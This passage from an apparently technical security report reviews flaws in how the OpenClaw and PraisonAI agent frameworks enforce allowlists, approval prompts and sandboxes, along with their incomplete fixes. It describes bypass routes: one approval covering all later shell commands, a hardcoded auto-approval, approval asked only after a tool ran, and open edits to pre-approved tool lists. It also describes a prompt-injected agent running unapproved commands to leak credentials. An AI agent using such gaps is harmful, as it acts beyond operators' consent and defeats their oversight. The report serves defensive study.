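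The personal Zalo adapter also recognised groups by their names, which can be changed, according to GitLab's *OpenClaw's Zalouser allowlist authorization matched mutable group names by default* (2026). Corgea reports that in the adapter for BlueBubbles, which connects OpenClaw to Apple's iMessage, a sender could match the allowlist through details of the conversation instead of their own identity.

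Two more flaws first appeared in May releases, according to NixOS, a Linux distribution that tracks vulnerabilities in the software it packages. One let people outside the permitted list perform unauthorised operations through the command-approval feature for the messaging app QQ. The other affected the sender list for the ClickClack channel. It isn't clear from NixOS's entries whether either flaw involved names, but both concern who may act through a channel.

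### Command rules that varied by computer

OpenClaw's messaging adapters differed partly because the messaging apps themselves differ. Its command policy also sometimes worked differently depending on the operating system or which component handled the request, although operators would expect it to work the same way on every computer.

The clearest example is CVE-2026-53853, a flaw in how OpenClaw handled the argument restrictions that operators can add to allowlist entries. According to Corgea, OpenClaw enforced these restrictions on Windows but skipped them when the gateway ran on Linux or macOS, where it accepted any arguments as long as the program's location matched. An operator who tested a restriction on Windows would have seen it work. The flaw affected only operators who had written such restrictions.

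On macOS, OpenClaw made a similar mistake with program names as it had with display names. An allowlist entry could be just a program's name, so another program with the same name could run without approval. OSV records the repair under GHSA-7f4q-9rqh-x36p. Like the Telegram repair, it stopped matching by name alone and converted old entries where possible, in this case to the program's last known location. A location is a better identifier than a name but weaker than a permanent account number, because someone with enough access can replace the file at that location.

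A third flaw was in OpenClaw's Mac companion app. GitLab's *OpenClaw macOS companion app (beta): allowlist parsing mismatch for system.run shell chains* (2026) describes a parsing mismatch that could let chained commands pass the allowlist check under certain settings.

The remaining cases concern nodes, OpenClaw's term for the computers or processes that run commands on the gateway's behalf. In February the maintainers fixed a flaw that let someone reuse an approval for one node on another, as Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25110* (2026) explains. In a version dated three days later, they also tied approvals to the environment settings a command would receive. OSV's *GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2* adds that most installations with a single operator didn't use this route.

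In June, differences between gateway and node environments led to another flaw, GHSA-8f46-3xx3-8c9m. According to the NixOS tracker, callers could use the mismatch to exceed their approved permissions. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62228* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 7.7. The February comparison of environment settings apparently did not cover every relevant difference.

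The table compares these cases. Blank cells mark details that the cited records do not give.

| Rule | Where it held | Where it failed | Repair | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command must meet the argument restrictions in its allowlist entry | Windows | Gateways on Linux and macOS | | 2026.5.12 |
| An entry for one program must not cover another with the same name | | Nodes on macOS | Require the program's location, convert old entries and reject new ones without a location | 2026.2.22 |
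| Chained commands must pass the allowlist check | | Companion app for macOS, under certain settings | | 2026.2.22 |
| An approval applies only to the intended node | | Commands sent to nodes | Store the node's identity with the approval | 2026.2.23 |
| An approval covers the environment settings | | Commands sent to nodes | Compare the settings and refuse if they differ | 2026.2.26 |
| A caller cannot exceed the approved permissions | | Setups with different gateway and node environments | | 2026.6.5 |

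Only one of the six records identifies a platform where the rule worked. Including this information in every advisory would let operators see whether their own setup was safe and show that the maintainers had checked the sibling paths.

### One check for every channel

*A Security Analysis* attributes the channel flaws to OpenClaw's architecture rather than to careless developers. Each adapter's developer had to choose which field identified a sender, and many independently chose the readable one. The study recommends that all adapters use a single shared function, which would accept a field for access control only if it is permanent and assigned by the platform, and reject any field the user can change. The project would accept new adapters only if they used this function.

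The study argues that this function would have prevented all 13 advisories. That may be slightly optimistic, since an adapter's author could still label a changeable field as permanent. But a reviewer can check an explicit label much more easily than an unstated assumption in the code, and the project would need to audit the comparison only once.

OpenClaw has since built something similar. Under OpenClaw's *Channel ingress API*, adapters supply facts about the sender and central code applies the access rules. Each identifier receives one of four grades:

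- "Verified" means that the platform's trusted connection ties this exact identifier to the sender.
- "Asserted" means that a trusted system vouches for the sender but does not prove the exact identifier.
- "Unverified" means that the identifier is stable but nobody has proved who owns it.
- "Mutable" means that people can change or share it, as with a display name.

By default, a match must be at least "asserted", so display names don't count. If the list entry and the sender's identifier have different grades, OpenClaw uses the weaker one. This is more precise than the study's proposal, because a permanent identifier is not much use if anyone can claim it.

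For example, Discord account numbers count as verified, but Slack's count only as asserted, because some messages arrive through a relay that doesn't prove who originally sent them. When an app's messages can arrive by several routes, developers must either choose a grade that every route can support or grade each route separately.

OpenClaw has been moving its channels gradually to the shared code for checking senders. The *Access groups* guide shipped with version 2026.5.7 listed six channels that used this code, and the current guide lists 19. Matrix, which had two rounds of name-matching flaws, is not on the current list, which may be incomplete. OpenClaw still calls the newer interface experimental.

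Separate adapters do let a project support many platforms quickly, because a developer who knows Matrix can add it without waiting for a central team to design a common system. They can also limit how many people a flaw affects, as when the Nextcloud flaw affected only people with that plugin.

When several messaging channels use the same code, a mistake in it can affect all of them, as can a repair. OSV's *OpenClaw's commands.allowFrom sender authorization accepted conversation identifiers via ctx.From* (2026) describes a check, used by several channels, that could accept a conversation's identifier as a sender's. If an operator had listed a Discord channel or WhatsApp group, its participants could gain permission to issue commands.

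Still, maintainers can correct that kind of error in one place. The name-matching mistake led to at least 18 advisories, with fixes from February to May. In the meantime, the project relied partly on developers remembering the other adapters. OpenClaw's *Repository Guidelines* (2026), in a copy from April, told contributors to consider every channel when changing shared logic such as allowlists. That advice is sensible but easy to forget with more than a dozen adapters.

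The argument from speed is strongest for the parts that differ between apps, such as logging in, receiving messages and identifying the permanent account number. It is much weaker for deciding who may instruct the agent, which can work the same way everywhere once the adapter has supplied the sender's account number and message. The same applies to command policy. Windows and Linux need different code to start a program, but an operator's restriction on the program's arguments should have the same effect on both.

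## PraisonAI approvals that were reused, overridden or asked for too late

PraisonAI is an open-source Python and TypeScript framework for building groups of agents that divide up a task. The project reports more than two million downloads, about 9,300 GitHub stars and over 600 releases in the past year. Unlike OpenClaw, which is a finished agent, PraisonAI is mainly a set of components that developers put into their own programs, so the person who answers an approval prompt may not be the one who configured it.

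The software comes in several packages with separate version numbers. Recent version numbers for the main Python package, praisonai, start with 4. Those for a smaller Python library, praisonaiagents, start with 1, as do those for the TypeScript package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software.

According to PraisonAI's documentation, agents wait for a person's approval before running dangerous tools. By default, nine tools count as dangerous, from web crawling (medium risk) to shell commands (critical risk). The approval prompt can appear in a terminal, in a chat app or on a local web page, and developers can also have another agent decide.

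Before PraisonAI asks a person to approve a tool, it checks whether the tool is already approved. An environment setting can approve everything, a task's configuration file can approve particular tools, or somebody may have approved the tool earlier in the session. These checks prevent unnecessary prompts, but a faulty check can skip a prompt that somebody needed. Three of the four flaws below involved these checks. In the other, PraisonAI asked for approval only after the tool had run.

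### One approval for every later command

PraisonAI's command-line guide rates shell commands as critical and lists their default behaviour as "Always prompts". The prompt shows the exact command and asks whether the user wants to execute "this critical risk tool". Most people would assume that answering "yes" approves only that command.

However, PraisonAI stored only the name of the tool. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2946* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-56074, explains that after someone approved one shell command, every later shell command in the same run went ahead without a prompt. The code had a function for clearing stored approvals, but the part that executes tools never called it. This is a failure at step 5 of the approval sequence, because the prompt was correct and the approval valid, but the framework then stored a much broader permission.

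After a user approved a command to list files, an agent misled by prompt injection could therefore run another that sent a password to an attacker. Each command received a copy of all the program's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and other credentials.

The attack worked only if the user had approved at least one shell command, which most people who give an agent a shell will eventually do. GitLab's *GHSA-ffp3-3562-8cv3* (2026) lists a severity of 5.5 out of 10, based on serious exposure of confidential data but no harm to files. That seems too low, since an unapproved shell command can delete files as easily as read them.

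In PraisonAI, an ordinary "yes" to one command was enough to approve others. OpenClaw's "allow always" flaw also extended one approval to other commands, but those operators had at least chosen to approve something permanently.

The advisory recommended that, for critical tools, PraisonAI either store a fingerprint of the tool's name and arguments or ask for approval every time. It also recommended removing credentials from the environment that commands receive. The advisory does not describe the code that the maintainers released.

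The records give different version numbers for the fix. GitLab lists 4.5.128, but the flaw is in praisonaiagents, whose version numbers start with 1. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-56074* (2026) gives 1.5.128, which is probably correct. A scanner that checks releases against 4.5.128 will treat every release of the library as vulnerable. PyPI Stats' *Praison AI agents for completing complex tasks with Self Reflection Agents* still showed the warning for version 1.6.168. Users who learn to ignore this permanent warning may also miss a valid one.

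In July, NVD's *CVE-2026-60087 Detail* (2026) described how PraisonAI versions before 1.6.78 stored approvals by tool name alone, which allowed file writes that nobody had reviewed. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-60087* (2026) lists praisonaiagents among the affected packages and reports no evidence of attacks as of 28 November.

Neither record explains how this flaw relates to the April fix, but it may come from the original recommendation, whose sample code used the fingerprint only for tools rated critical. PraisonAI rates file writing as high, one level lower, so the sample code would still have approved it by name. If the maintainers followed the recommendation closely, they would have left the flaw that appeared in July.

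### How much one "yes" should cover

PraisonAI's developers designed it to remember approvals. Its guide, *Approval System*, lists avoiding duplicate prompts as a feature and gives an example in which a user requests the same file listing twice but sees a prompt only the first time. The guide also advises developers to minimise "approval fatigue", in which people see so many prompts that they stop reading them. Few people would want a second prompt in that example, but the code had no way to distinguish a repeated command from a new one.

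Suppose an agent works on a software project over two sessions. In each session it requests 20 shell commands, of which 12 run the same test, seven list the contents of different folders and one deletes a folder. The test comes first, and the user approves every request.

| What one approval covers | Prompts over two sessions | Commands covered by one prompt | Deletions the user sees beforehand |
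|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 40 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Identical commands, until the session ends | 18 | 12 for the test, 1 for each other command | 2 of 2 |
| Commands that match a pattern, until the session ends | 6 | 12 for the test, 7 for listings, 1 for the deletion | 2 of 2 |
| Any use of the tool, until the session ends | 2 | 20 | 0 of 2 |
| Any use of the tool, permanently | 1 | 40, and all later commands | 0 of 2 |

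PraisonAI's approvals covered any use of the tool until the session ended. In this example, that cuts 40 prompts to two, but the user never sees either deletion, and those are the calls that matter most. Approving patterns, such as "list any folder in this project", takes only six prompts and still shows the user both deletions.

Patterns would have less of an advantage if the agent's work were more varied. They are also hard to write well. For example, a pattern that covers every command of a version-control program includes both those that display old work and those that overwrite it. The framework must also interpret each command correctly to decide whether it matches, which OpenClaw repeatedly failed to do. Matching identical commands avoids most of that interpretation.

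GitLab faced the same trade-off with Duo, its coding assistant. According to GitLab's *Duo should remember command/tool approvals*, the first version stored a fingerprint of the exact call, so a slightly different call needed a new approval. GitLab planned to add approvals for groups of calls, such as every use of a particular package manager.

PraisonAI's documentation now describes saved approval rules that can match a pattern of arguments. PraisonAI stores these rules in a project file and encourages teams to share it, so one person's approval can become a permanent rule for colleagues. This is convenient for routine commands, but teams should review changes to the file as carefully as changes to code.

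PraisonAI also lets users approve tools by risk level. For production scripts, its command-line guide suggests approving everything up to "high", so that only critical tools such as the shell trigger a prompt. But deleting a file is rated "high", so an agent with this setting can delete files without asking.

Broad approval can be reasonable, for instance when an agent works in a disposable sandbox with nothing valuable inside. PraisonAI's mistake was to show people one command and record their consent to all commands. A prompt that stated the real scope would have prevented the misunderstanding, though many users would presumably have said no.

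### A manual setting that had no effect

PraisonAI's web interface for chatting with agents is based on a toolkit called Chainlit. Administrators could set its approval mode to "manual", "scoped" or "auto". An administrator who chose "manual" would have expected the interface to ask before the agent ran a shell command.

Corgea's *Hardcoded `approval_mode="auto"` in Chainlit UI Overrides Administrator Configuration* traces the problem to two PraisonAI files, one for the chat page and one for the coding page. Both files read the administrator's setting correctly, then replaced it with automatic approval two lines later. The error was at step 2, where policy determines whether to ask for approval, so no prompt reached a person. A comment beside the line described it as a trust mode, which suggests that a developer added it deliberately without considering administrators who wanted something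 stricter.

An attacker needed to log in, but that was easy if the administrator had kept the default username and password. An attacker could also use prompt injection, because the agent read web search results and uploaded files. PraisonAI's command filters looked for symbols that join several commands together, so a single destructive command could pass.

The flaw affected all versions of the main Python package before 4.5.128, according to GitLab's *GHSA-qwgj-rrpj-75xm* (2026), which lists a severity of 8.8. That score is higher than the one for the stored approvals, partly because an attacker could reach the web interface over a network. The flaw received a CVE number in June (OSV, *CVE-2026-56075*, 2026).

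The advisory recommended deleting the overriding line from both files. That would restore the administrator's choice, but the default was also automatic approval, so anyone who hadn't chosen a setting would still see no prompts. Manual approval would be a safer default for software that can run shell commands on a server.

The advisory also suggested replacing the filters with a list of permitted programs. Its sample list included programming languages, which can do almost anything, so the list would not have restricted a determined attacker much.

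This flaw would have been hard to find by testing the settings code alone, because that code worked. A useful test would set the mode to "manual", open each interface and check that a prompt appears before the agent runs a command.

PraisonAI's approval settings are also easy to misread. According to one page of the Python documentation, setting "approval" to true automatically approves all dangerous tools for that agent. In the TypeScript guide, the same setting makes every tool call wait for approval. The pages may describe different versions, but a developer who moves from TypeScript to Python could turn approvals off while trying to turn them on. The command-line option "approve-all-tools" sounds as if it approves everything, but it makes PraisonAI request approval for every tool.

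PraisonAI's *Approval* notes that asynchronous calls, which let a program do other work while it waits, previously bypassed approval prompts. PraisonAI now applies the same checks to synchronous and asynchronous calls. If an asynchronous call needs approval and the only way to ask is through the terminal, PraisonAI refuses it. This may inconvenience developers, but it is right to refuse the call when nobody can answer the prompt.

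### Approval requested after the tool had run

The third advisory, CVE-2026-57137, concerns the TypeScript package. Developers could supply a callback, a function that PraisonAI called whenever the model requested a tool. PraisonAI described this callback as being for approval, and the example callback asked a user and returned the answer. A developer would expect a "no" to prevent the tool from running.

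Corgea's *npm PraisonAI AgentLoop onToolCall approval runs after tool execution* explains that PraisonAI passed the tools to the AI SDK, another TypeScript toolkit, which ran them automatically while generating the model's response. PraisonAI called the approval function only after that response came back, so the action at step 6 happened before the framework had shown it to anyone at step 3.

For example, suppose an agent is about to email a contract to the wrong client:

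1. The model requests the email tool with the wrong address.
2. The AI SDK runs the tool, and the email goes out.
3. PraisonAI receives the tool's result.
4. PraisonAI calls the approval function, which asks the user whether to send the email.
5. The user notices the wrong address and answers "no".
6. PraisonAI stops the run and records the reason as "tool_rejected".

The client has the contract, but the email is recorded as rejected by the user, so the user has no reason to ask the client to delete it. If the contract later leaks, an investigator may rule out this email because it appears to have been rejected. The false record can do more damage than the early execution, since people can often limit the harm from a mistake if they learn of it quickly.

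PraisonAI kept the tool's result alongside the rejection, so an attentive investigator could have noticed that the rejected tool had run.

The person who reported the flaw demonstrated it with a harmless tool that added one to a counter and an approval function that always refused. After the refusal, the counter stood at one. When they changed the order so that approval came first, the counter stayed at zero and there was no result. The test used a simulated model response, so the finding did not depend on how any particular model behaved.

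Developers could easily miss this mistake because the program appears to run the tool when the user approves, and to stop and report a rejection when the user refuses. Only a test that checks whether the tool acted would find the problem.

The reporter found the flaw in version 1.4.0 and in all five later releases tested. Version 1.3.6 did not yet offer this function, so the callback probably never could prevent a tool call before the fix. GitLab's *GHSA-h2w2-v7j6-xqm4* (2026) lists 1.7.2 as the fixed version and rates the severity 8.8.

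The severity depended on what the developer had built. A weather lookup that runs before approval does no harm, but a payment might be impossible to reverse. The advisory acknowledged that a lower severity score could be reasonable for a script on someone's own computer, and a higher one for a public service that accepts requests without a login.

It recommended two repairs. PraisonAI could give the AI SDK only a description of each tool, ask for approval, and run the tool itself once approved. Or it could use the AI SDK's own approval setting, which Chat SDK's *Tool Approval* describes as pausing before the tool executes. The second repair is probably more reliable, because the component that runs the tool would also enforce the answer.

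The advisory also proposed tests to check that, in the corrected code, a denied tool never runs, an approved tool runs exactly once, and a rejection never appears together with a result from the rejected tool. Other frameworks could use the same tests, because the tests check what the tool did and don't rely on the status the framework reports.

### Pre-approved tools that anyone could add

PraisonAI's gateway, a server that agents can use to handle approvals, keeps an allowlist of tools. The list is safe only if nobody but the operator can change it.

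GCVE's *GHSA-4WR3-F4P3-5WJH* (2026) describes how others could edit the list of tools that run without approval. The gateway required an access token for edits only if the operator had configured one. By default there was no token, so the gateway accepted every request. Any program able to connect could add the shell tool to the list, and agents that relied on the gateway for approvals would then run shell commands without asking.

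This was another failure at step 2. The gateway applied its list correctly, but the list no longer reflected the operator's decisions. The related OpenClaw flaw required a stolen access token, but an attacker didn't need a token with PraisonAI's default settings.

The gateway normally accepted connections only from the same computer, which kept out most strangers but not a malicious program the operator had installed by accident. The advisory adds that another reported flaw, in how the gateway handled requests from web pages, could let any website the operator visited change the list through their browser.

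Added tools stayed on the list until the gateway stopped, and PraisonAI kept no log of changes. An operator who noticed something odd and restarted the gateway would erase both the attacker's additions and the evidence of them. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40149* (2026) rates the flaw 7.9 and reports that it affected all versions before 4.5.128, which fixed it.

The advisory's preferred fix was to require a token for the approval functions, even during development, and refuse all changes if the operator had not set one. The alternative, banning high-risk tools from the list, would be weaker because developers can add their own dangerous tools under any name, and strangers could still edit the rest of the list. Neither proposal included a log of changes, which would help operators find out whether anyone had tampered with the list before the upgrade.

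Later advisories describe other ways to approve tools without the operator's consent. Averlon's *GHSA-4869-x4pr-q22x* describes a service that let anyone submit a workflow that approved its own dangerous tools. The advisory rates the flaw 9.8 and lists no fixed version. GitLab's *GHSA-8579-rgg5-ph2m* (2026) reports that PraisonAI's Discord approvals accepted a "yes" from anyone who could post in the channel.

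GitLab also describes a flaw in PraisonAI's recipes, which are packaged workflows that people can get from others. A recipe could approve the shell tool for itself even if the operator running it had not allowed dangerous tools. A login requirement would not prevent this, because the operator starts the recipe willingly. PraisonAI would need to treat any approval inside a recipe as a request for the operator to decide.

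## A PraisonAI fix that missed a second code path

PraisonAI's recipes were also involved in a flaw that the maintainers had supposedly already fixed. In April 2026, they changed PraisonAI to load tools from a local file only if the operator had opted in. The change covered two places in the code that loaded such files but missed a third, which prepared tools for recipes and kept loading the files without consent.

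To find this kind of gap, researchers who study recurring bugs first identify the invariant a fix should restore. Here, the invariant is that PraisonAI never runs a local tool file without the operator's consent. They then list every code path that should obey it and test each one separately, because repeating the attack from the original report tests only one path.

Listing the paths is usually the hardest step. Researchers can read the source code or search for code that resembles what the maintainers repaired. *Multi-Agent End-to-End Vulnerability Management for Mitigating Recurring Vulnerabilities* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that similarity searches are fast but raise many false alarms, because a vulnerable function and its repaired version can be almost identical. Similarity searches can also miss paths that look different from the repaired code but should follow the same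 rule.

### Four ways a flaw can come back

People often use "incomplete fix" for any flaw that reappears, but there are several possibilities:

- An incomplete fix leaves another path unprotected, as with PraisonAI's recipes.
- A variant is a different input that breaks the same invariant, often on the same path. The alternative option spellings that got past OpenClaw's command checker were variants.
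- A regression is something that worked until a later change broke it. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, describe a Linux kernel fix that was supposed to reject invalid names for network devices. The developer misread a return value, so the new check also rejected most valid names.
- A copied flaw spreads when developers reuse vulnerable code. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, found one in the Linux kernel. Maintainers had fixed a flaw in the code for 12 processor types in 2017. A year later, developers added a thirteenth type by reusing existing code, and left out the fix.

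These categories overlap, but they call for different responses. More tests of the repaired path may reveal a variant of the flaw, but they won't find a second path. Fixing a flaw in the original code doesn't fix copies of it, which may belong to other projects.

Zheng and colleagues built a system of AI agents that finds copied flaws and adapts existing fixes to them. On 78 real cases, it detected and repaired 51 vulnerabilities. Parts of the system used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a version with current models would probably do better.

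### How often a first fix falls short

Qi and colleagues examined 25,113 open-source software vulnerabilities recorded up to May 2025 and found that 1,646 had more than one patch. About half of those needed separate patches for different versions or related projects, which is normal maintenance. In 641 cases the first fix was incomplete, and in 119 it introduced a new bug.

By that count, about 2.6% of the vulnerabilities had an incomplete first fix. Liu and colleagues cite 12%, from research published in 2017. The 2.6% figure is probably an underestimate, because Qi and colleagues looked for several patches listed under one CVE number. PraisonAI's missed loader received a new number, so they would have counted it as a separate vulnerability.

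The method also affects how quickly developers appear to notice their mistakes. Qi and colleagues report the time between the first and last patch for 518 incomplete fixes, and it was less than a day for 336 of them. In the kernel study, most corrections took between 50 and 200 days, and one took 1,564. Liu and colleagues searched for fixes that public records described as incomplete or incorrect, which probably favours mistakes that lasted long enough for someone to write about them. Their sample had only 26 cases, and they completed the work by August 2022.

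Both studies help explain why developers miss a code path. Vulnerability reports often describe only one route of attack, so maintainers block that route first. Liu and colleagues found that some kernel developers mistook a symptom for the cause. Others understood the cause but overlooked similar modules, or introduced a new error in the fix.

Experienced developers make these mistakes too. Qi and colleagues report that when a first patch introduced a new vulnerability, the patch's author was almost always a founder, core developer or early collaborator. Senior developers may simply write most of the security fixes, so this doesn't mean they are more careless.

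Automated searches for incomplete fixes have had limited success. Liu and colleagues extracted patterns from the fixes for 1,615 kernel vulnerabilities and looked for similar components that lacked the same change. They found two incomplete fixes, one of which was the copied flaw described above. Qi and colleagues tested seven vulnerability detectors on incomplete fixes, and all scored below 50% accuracy. The detectors often classified a function the same way before and after its repair. But the test excluded large language models because they might have seen the answers in training, so it is weak evidence of what current AI systems can do.

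### Four rounds of repairs

PraisonAI lets developers add their own tools by writing them in a Python file in the project's folder. PraisonAI has to run the file to load the tools, so any other code in it runs too. OSV's *CVE-2026-40156* (2026) explains that this happened at startup, before any agent began work. An approval prompt for tool calls would therefore have come too late to stop that code.

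The flaw put people at risk if they started PraisonAI in a folder that someone else could change, such as a shared project or a downloaded repository. OSV's *CVE-2026-40287* (2026) notes that PraisonAI loaded the file without validating it, sandboxing it or asking the user. The main fix blocked local tools unless the operator turned on a setting to allow them. This was tool gating rather than an approval prompt, because the operator consented in advance.

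It took four advisories to apply the rule more widely:

- On 10 April 2026, CVE-2026-40156 covered the main tool loader. The listed fix was version 4.5.128.
- On 14 April, CVE-2026-40287 covered the main loader again, along with a second one used for calls. The maintainers made both check the new setting, and listed 4.5.139 as the fixed version.
- On 6 May, OSV's *GHSA-xcmw-grxf-wjhj* (2026) described the missed loader for recipes. This was CVE-2026-44334, which the maintainers fixed in 4.6.32.
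- On 29 May, GitLab's *CVE-2026-47398* (2026) described two more missed places, in code that sets up agents from configuration files. Version 4.6.40 fixed those.

The recipe flaw was in some ways worse than the earlier one. OSV's *CVE-2026-44334* (2026) reports that an attacker could trigger it over a network and, by default, without logging in. An operator who had read the April advisory and left local tools off would have had good reason to feel safe.

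OSV's *CVE-2026-47398* (2026) calls the 4.6.32 repair a "chokepoint refactor", meaning a reorganisation that sends different cases through one check. The design is sound, but it protects only code that uses the check, and two places did not. The main loader and the missed places all used the same Python operation to run a file. A text search for that operation in April would have produced a list of code to review.

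PraisonAI had another incomplete fix around the same time, involving file paths. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47394*, the original advisory named four vulnerable functions, but the maintainers added a path check to only three of them. They also left unchanged two neighbouring functions that had the same weakness but weren't mentioned in the advisory. Checking the fix against the advisory would have caught the fourth function, but finding the other two would have required searching the surrounding code.

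### Testing both paths

In *Beyond the Patch*, independent researcher Garware (2026) used the recipe flaw to test whether repeating a reported attack is enough to confirm a fix. Garware ran two tests on each of three PraisonAI versions. One repeated the original trigger from CVE-2026-40287, and the other tried the second code path, which handles recipes.

Both tests used a harmless tool file that only left markers to show it had run. With local tools switched off, a marker meant that PraisonAI had run the file despite the setting. But a missing marker didn't prove that the check worked, because the test itself could be broken. If the package had failed to install properly, for instance, the file wouldn't have run either.

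Garware therefore added a permitted action to each test. With local tools switched on, the same loader had to run the same harmless file. The result was "inconclusive" if the file didn't run, and otherwise either "violation" or "no violation observed".

In version 4.5.139, both paths broke the rule. In 4.6.31, the reported attack no longer worked, but the second path still ran the file. Anyone who repeated only the reported attack would have concluded that the maintainers had solved the problem. In 4.6.32, neither test showed a violation.

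The advisory listed version 4.5.139 as fixed, but when Garware opened the published packages, he found the check only in 4.5.140 and not in 4.5.139. Users who installed exactly the version listed as fixed apparently remained exposed to the original flaw too.

Garware also checked the test program on 14 staged scenarios, 12 of which contained a deliberate fault such as a failed control or a leftover marker. The program gave the expected verdict each time, which makes it less likely that the PraisonAI results came from a mistake in the setup. Garware got the same verdicts on Windows and Linux, but nobody else had repeated the work.

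The study also compared versions before and after five fixes in Langroid, Agno and CrewAI, three other open-source agent frameworks. The permitted action succeeded in every test.

| Framework and component | Rule | Violation | No violation observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langroid, file tools | Reading and writing stay inside the working folder | 0.63.0 | 0.64.0 |
| Langroid, expression evaluator | Expressions cannot reach Python's dangerous built-in functions | 0.65.1 | 0.65.2 |
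| Langroid, tool dispatch | Only an authorised sender can trigger a tool | 0.65.2 | 0.65.3 |
| Agno, Python tools | Reading stays inside the chosen folder | 2.3.23 | 2.3.24 |
| CrewAI, file writer | Writing stays inside the chosen folder | 1.11.0 | 1.11.1 |

These comparisons suggest that the fixes worked for the inputs Garware tried. They also show that a version described as fixed can still be vulnerable. Langroid 0.65.2 had a safer expression evaluator but still had the flaw in tool dispatch. CrewAI's CVE record lists no fixed version. Other databases implied that 1.11.0 was safe, but it failed the test.

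The five comparisons do not show that incomplete fixes are common in agent frameworks, because Garware chose flaws that were practical to reproduce. Only the PraisonAI case involved two distinct paths. The other tests used different inputs or actions on a path the maintainers had already repaired. Garware had also reported one of the Langroid flaws and used it only to calibrate the method.

The PraisonAI result also has limits. Garware called the loading functions directly, which shows how they behave but does not reproduce an attack on a running server. The result "no violation observed" at 4.6.32 applied only to the two paths tested. The two places described in CVE-2026-47398 still lacked the check in that version. Garware knew about them but didn't test them, and the paper describes them as unfixed, although OSV and GitLab list 4.6.40 as the fixed version.

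Testing two paths is better than testing one, but it can still miss a third. Garware found the sibling path by reading the code, and the test could not show whether the list of paths was complete. The method is still useful for maintainers because each additional path needs only one harmless test and one permitted action. Garware did not measure how long this takes.

### Approvals through Slack, Telegram and Discord

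PraisonAI sends approval prompts through messaging apps, with a separate backend for each app. An answer should count only if it refers to the request in question and comes from someone authorized to approve it. The Discord backend checked neither, a flaw that Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-61757* (2026) lists as CVE-2026-56832.

The advisory in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3506* (2026) compares three backends:

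| Backend | Which answers counted | Tied to the request? | Could the operator name approvers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Replies in the prompt's thread | Yes | No |
| Telegram | Button presses or replies attached to the prompt | Yes | No |
| Discord | Any later message in the channel that read as a "yes", unless a bot sent it | No | No |

The Discord flaw could cause accidents as well as help attackers. PraisonAI accepts words such as "ok", "go" and "confirm" as approval. If an agent asks to delete a folder while two colleagues are arranging lunch in the same channel, PraisonAI could treat one colleague's "ok" to the other as permission to delete the folder. On Slack, the "ok" would count only if someone posted it in the prompt's thread.

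The person who reported the flaw tested all three backends with simulated messages, and each accepted an approval from someone the operator had never chosen as an approver. The Discord backend recorded that person's identity with the decision but had no list of approvers to check it against.

PraisonAI documented four settings for each messaging backend: an access token, a channel or chat, a time limit and how often to check for replies. None specified who could approve, so an operator could restrict approvals only by controlling who could post in the channel or by sending prompts directly to one person. According to the advisory, a private channel containing only trusted approvers is not unsafe in itself.

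But PraisonAI's guide recommended a shared Slack channel so that a team in several time zones could respond, which made everyone in the channel an approver. A team might add a contractor to follow a project without intending to let them approve shell commands. PraisonAI also accepted answers such as "yes, but change the path" and used a language model to work out the new arguments, so whoever answered could influence what the tool did as well as whether it ran.

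GitLab gives the Discord flaw two CWE labels, one for insufficient checks that data is authentic and one for incorrect authorization. The labels correspond fairly well to the two missing conditions, and the difference between them affects how to fix the flaw.

If the maintainers had only copied Slack's behaviour to Discord, an unrelated "ok" would no longer approve anything. All three backends would behave the same way, so comparing them would reveal no problem. But the contractor could still approve a shell command by replying in the right place.

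Comparing sibling paths can reveal a missing rule only if at least one of the paths enforces it. To find a rule that all of them lack, developers have to ask what the approval is for. If its purpose is to obtain consent from a responsible person, the software has to identify that person.

HumanLayer, a toolkit for adding human approval to agents, lets developers specify which Slack users may respond. Chat SDK also accepts a list of approvers. If someone else clicks a button, it posts a notice and keeps waiting for an authorised answer. The list is optional in both toolkits, so a developer who forgets it could have much the same problem as PraisonAI.

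The PraisonAI advisory recommended tying every Discord answer to its request and adding a list of approvers to all the messaging backends. It also proposed three tests for Discord: an unrelated "yes" should have no effect, a reply from someone who isn't an approver should have no effect, and a proper reply from an approver should succeed. The last test serves the same purpose as Garware's permitted action, since a backend that ignored everybody would pass the first two.

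The maintainers fixed the Discord flaw in version 4.6.59. The listed vulnerability covers only Discord, so teams that approve actions through Slack or Telegram should check whether their version lets them name approvers. If it doesn't, they can send approval prompts to a channel where only approvers can post.

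## Sandboxes that depended on configuration

Checking who answers an approval prompt helps only if the framework shows one. Many frameworks require approval for fewer actions inside a sandbox, and some, such as Hermes Agent, skip prompts inside containers by design. If the sandbox fails, an action can reach files or services outside it without anyone having had a chance to refuse.

Claude Code shows how much can depend on a sandbox's configuration. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Sandboxing*, users set boundaries in advance instead of approving or rejecting each shell command. The 84% drop in prompts that Wang and colleagues cited comes from Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* and refers to the company's internal use.

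### What each layer enforces

People use "sandbox" for several mechanisms, which developers often combine. In the table, the host is the computer the sandbox runs on, and the kernel is the core of the host's operating system.

| Layer | What enforces the limit | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path check | The framework's own code | Which files the framework's tools can read or change | Shell commands, and any tool that skips the check |
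| Operating-system restriction | The host's kernel | The files, network connections and system functions available to a program | Programs started outside the restriction, and flaws in the kernel |
| Container | The host's kernel, set up by an engine such as Docker | A program's view of files, other programs and the network | Anything shared with the container, and flaws in the kernel |
| Virtual machine | A separate kernel on simulated hardware | The same, without sharing the host's kernel | Shared folders, permitted network connections, and flaws in the software that runs the machine |

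The folder limits that failed in Langroid, Agno and CrewAI were path checks, which are easy to add but have to be applied by every tool. At the lower layers, the kernel blocks a forbidden action whichever tool requests it, so enforcement doesn't depend on each tool's developer remembering a check.

Even a stronger sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. Claude Code's sandboxed shell restricts shell commands, but Anthropic notes that the built-in file tools, Model Context Protocol servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) still run directly on the host. To contain those too, users have to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

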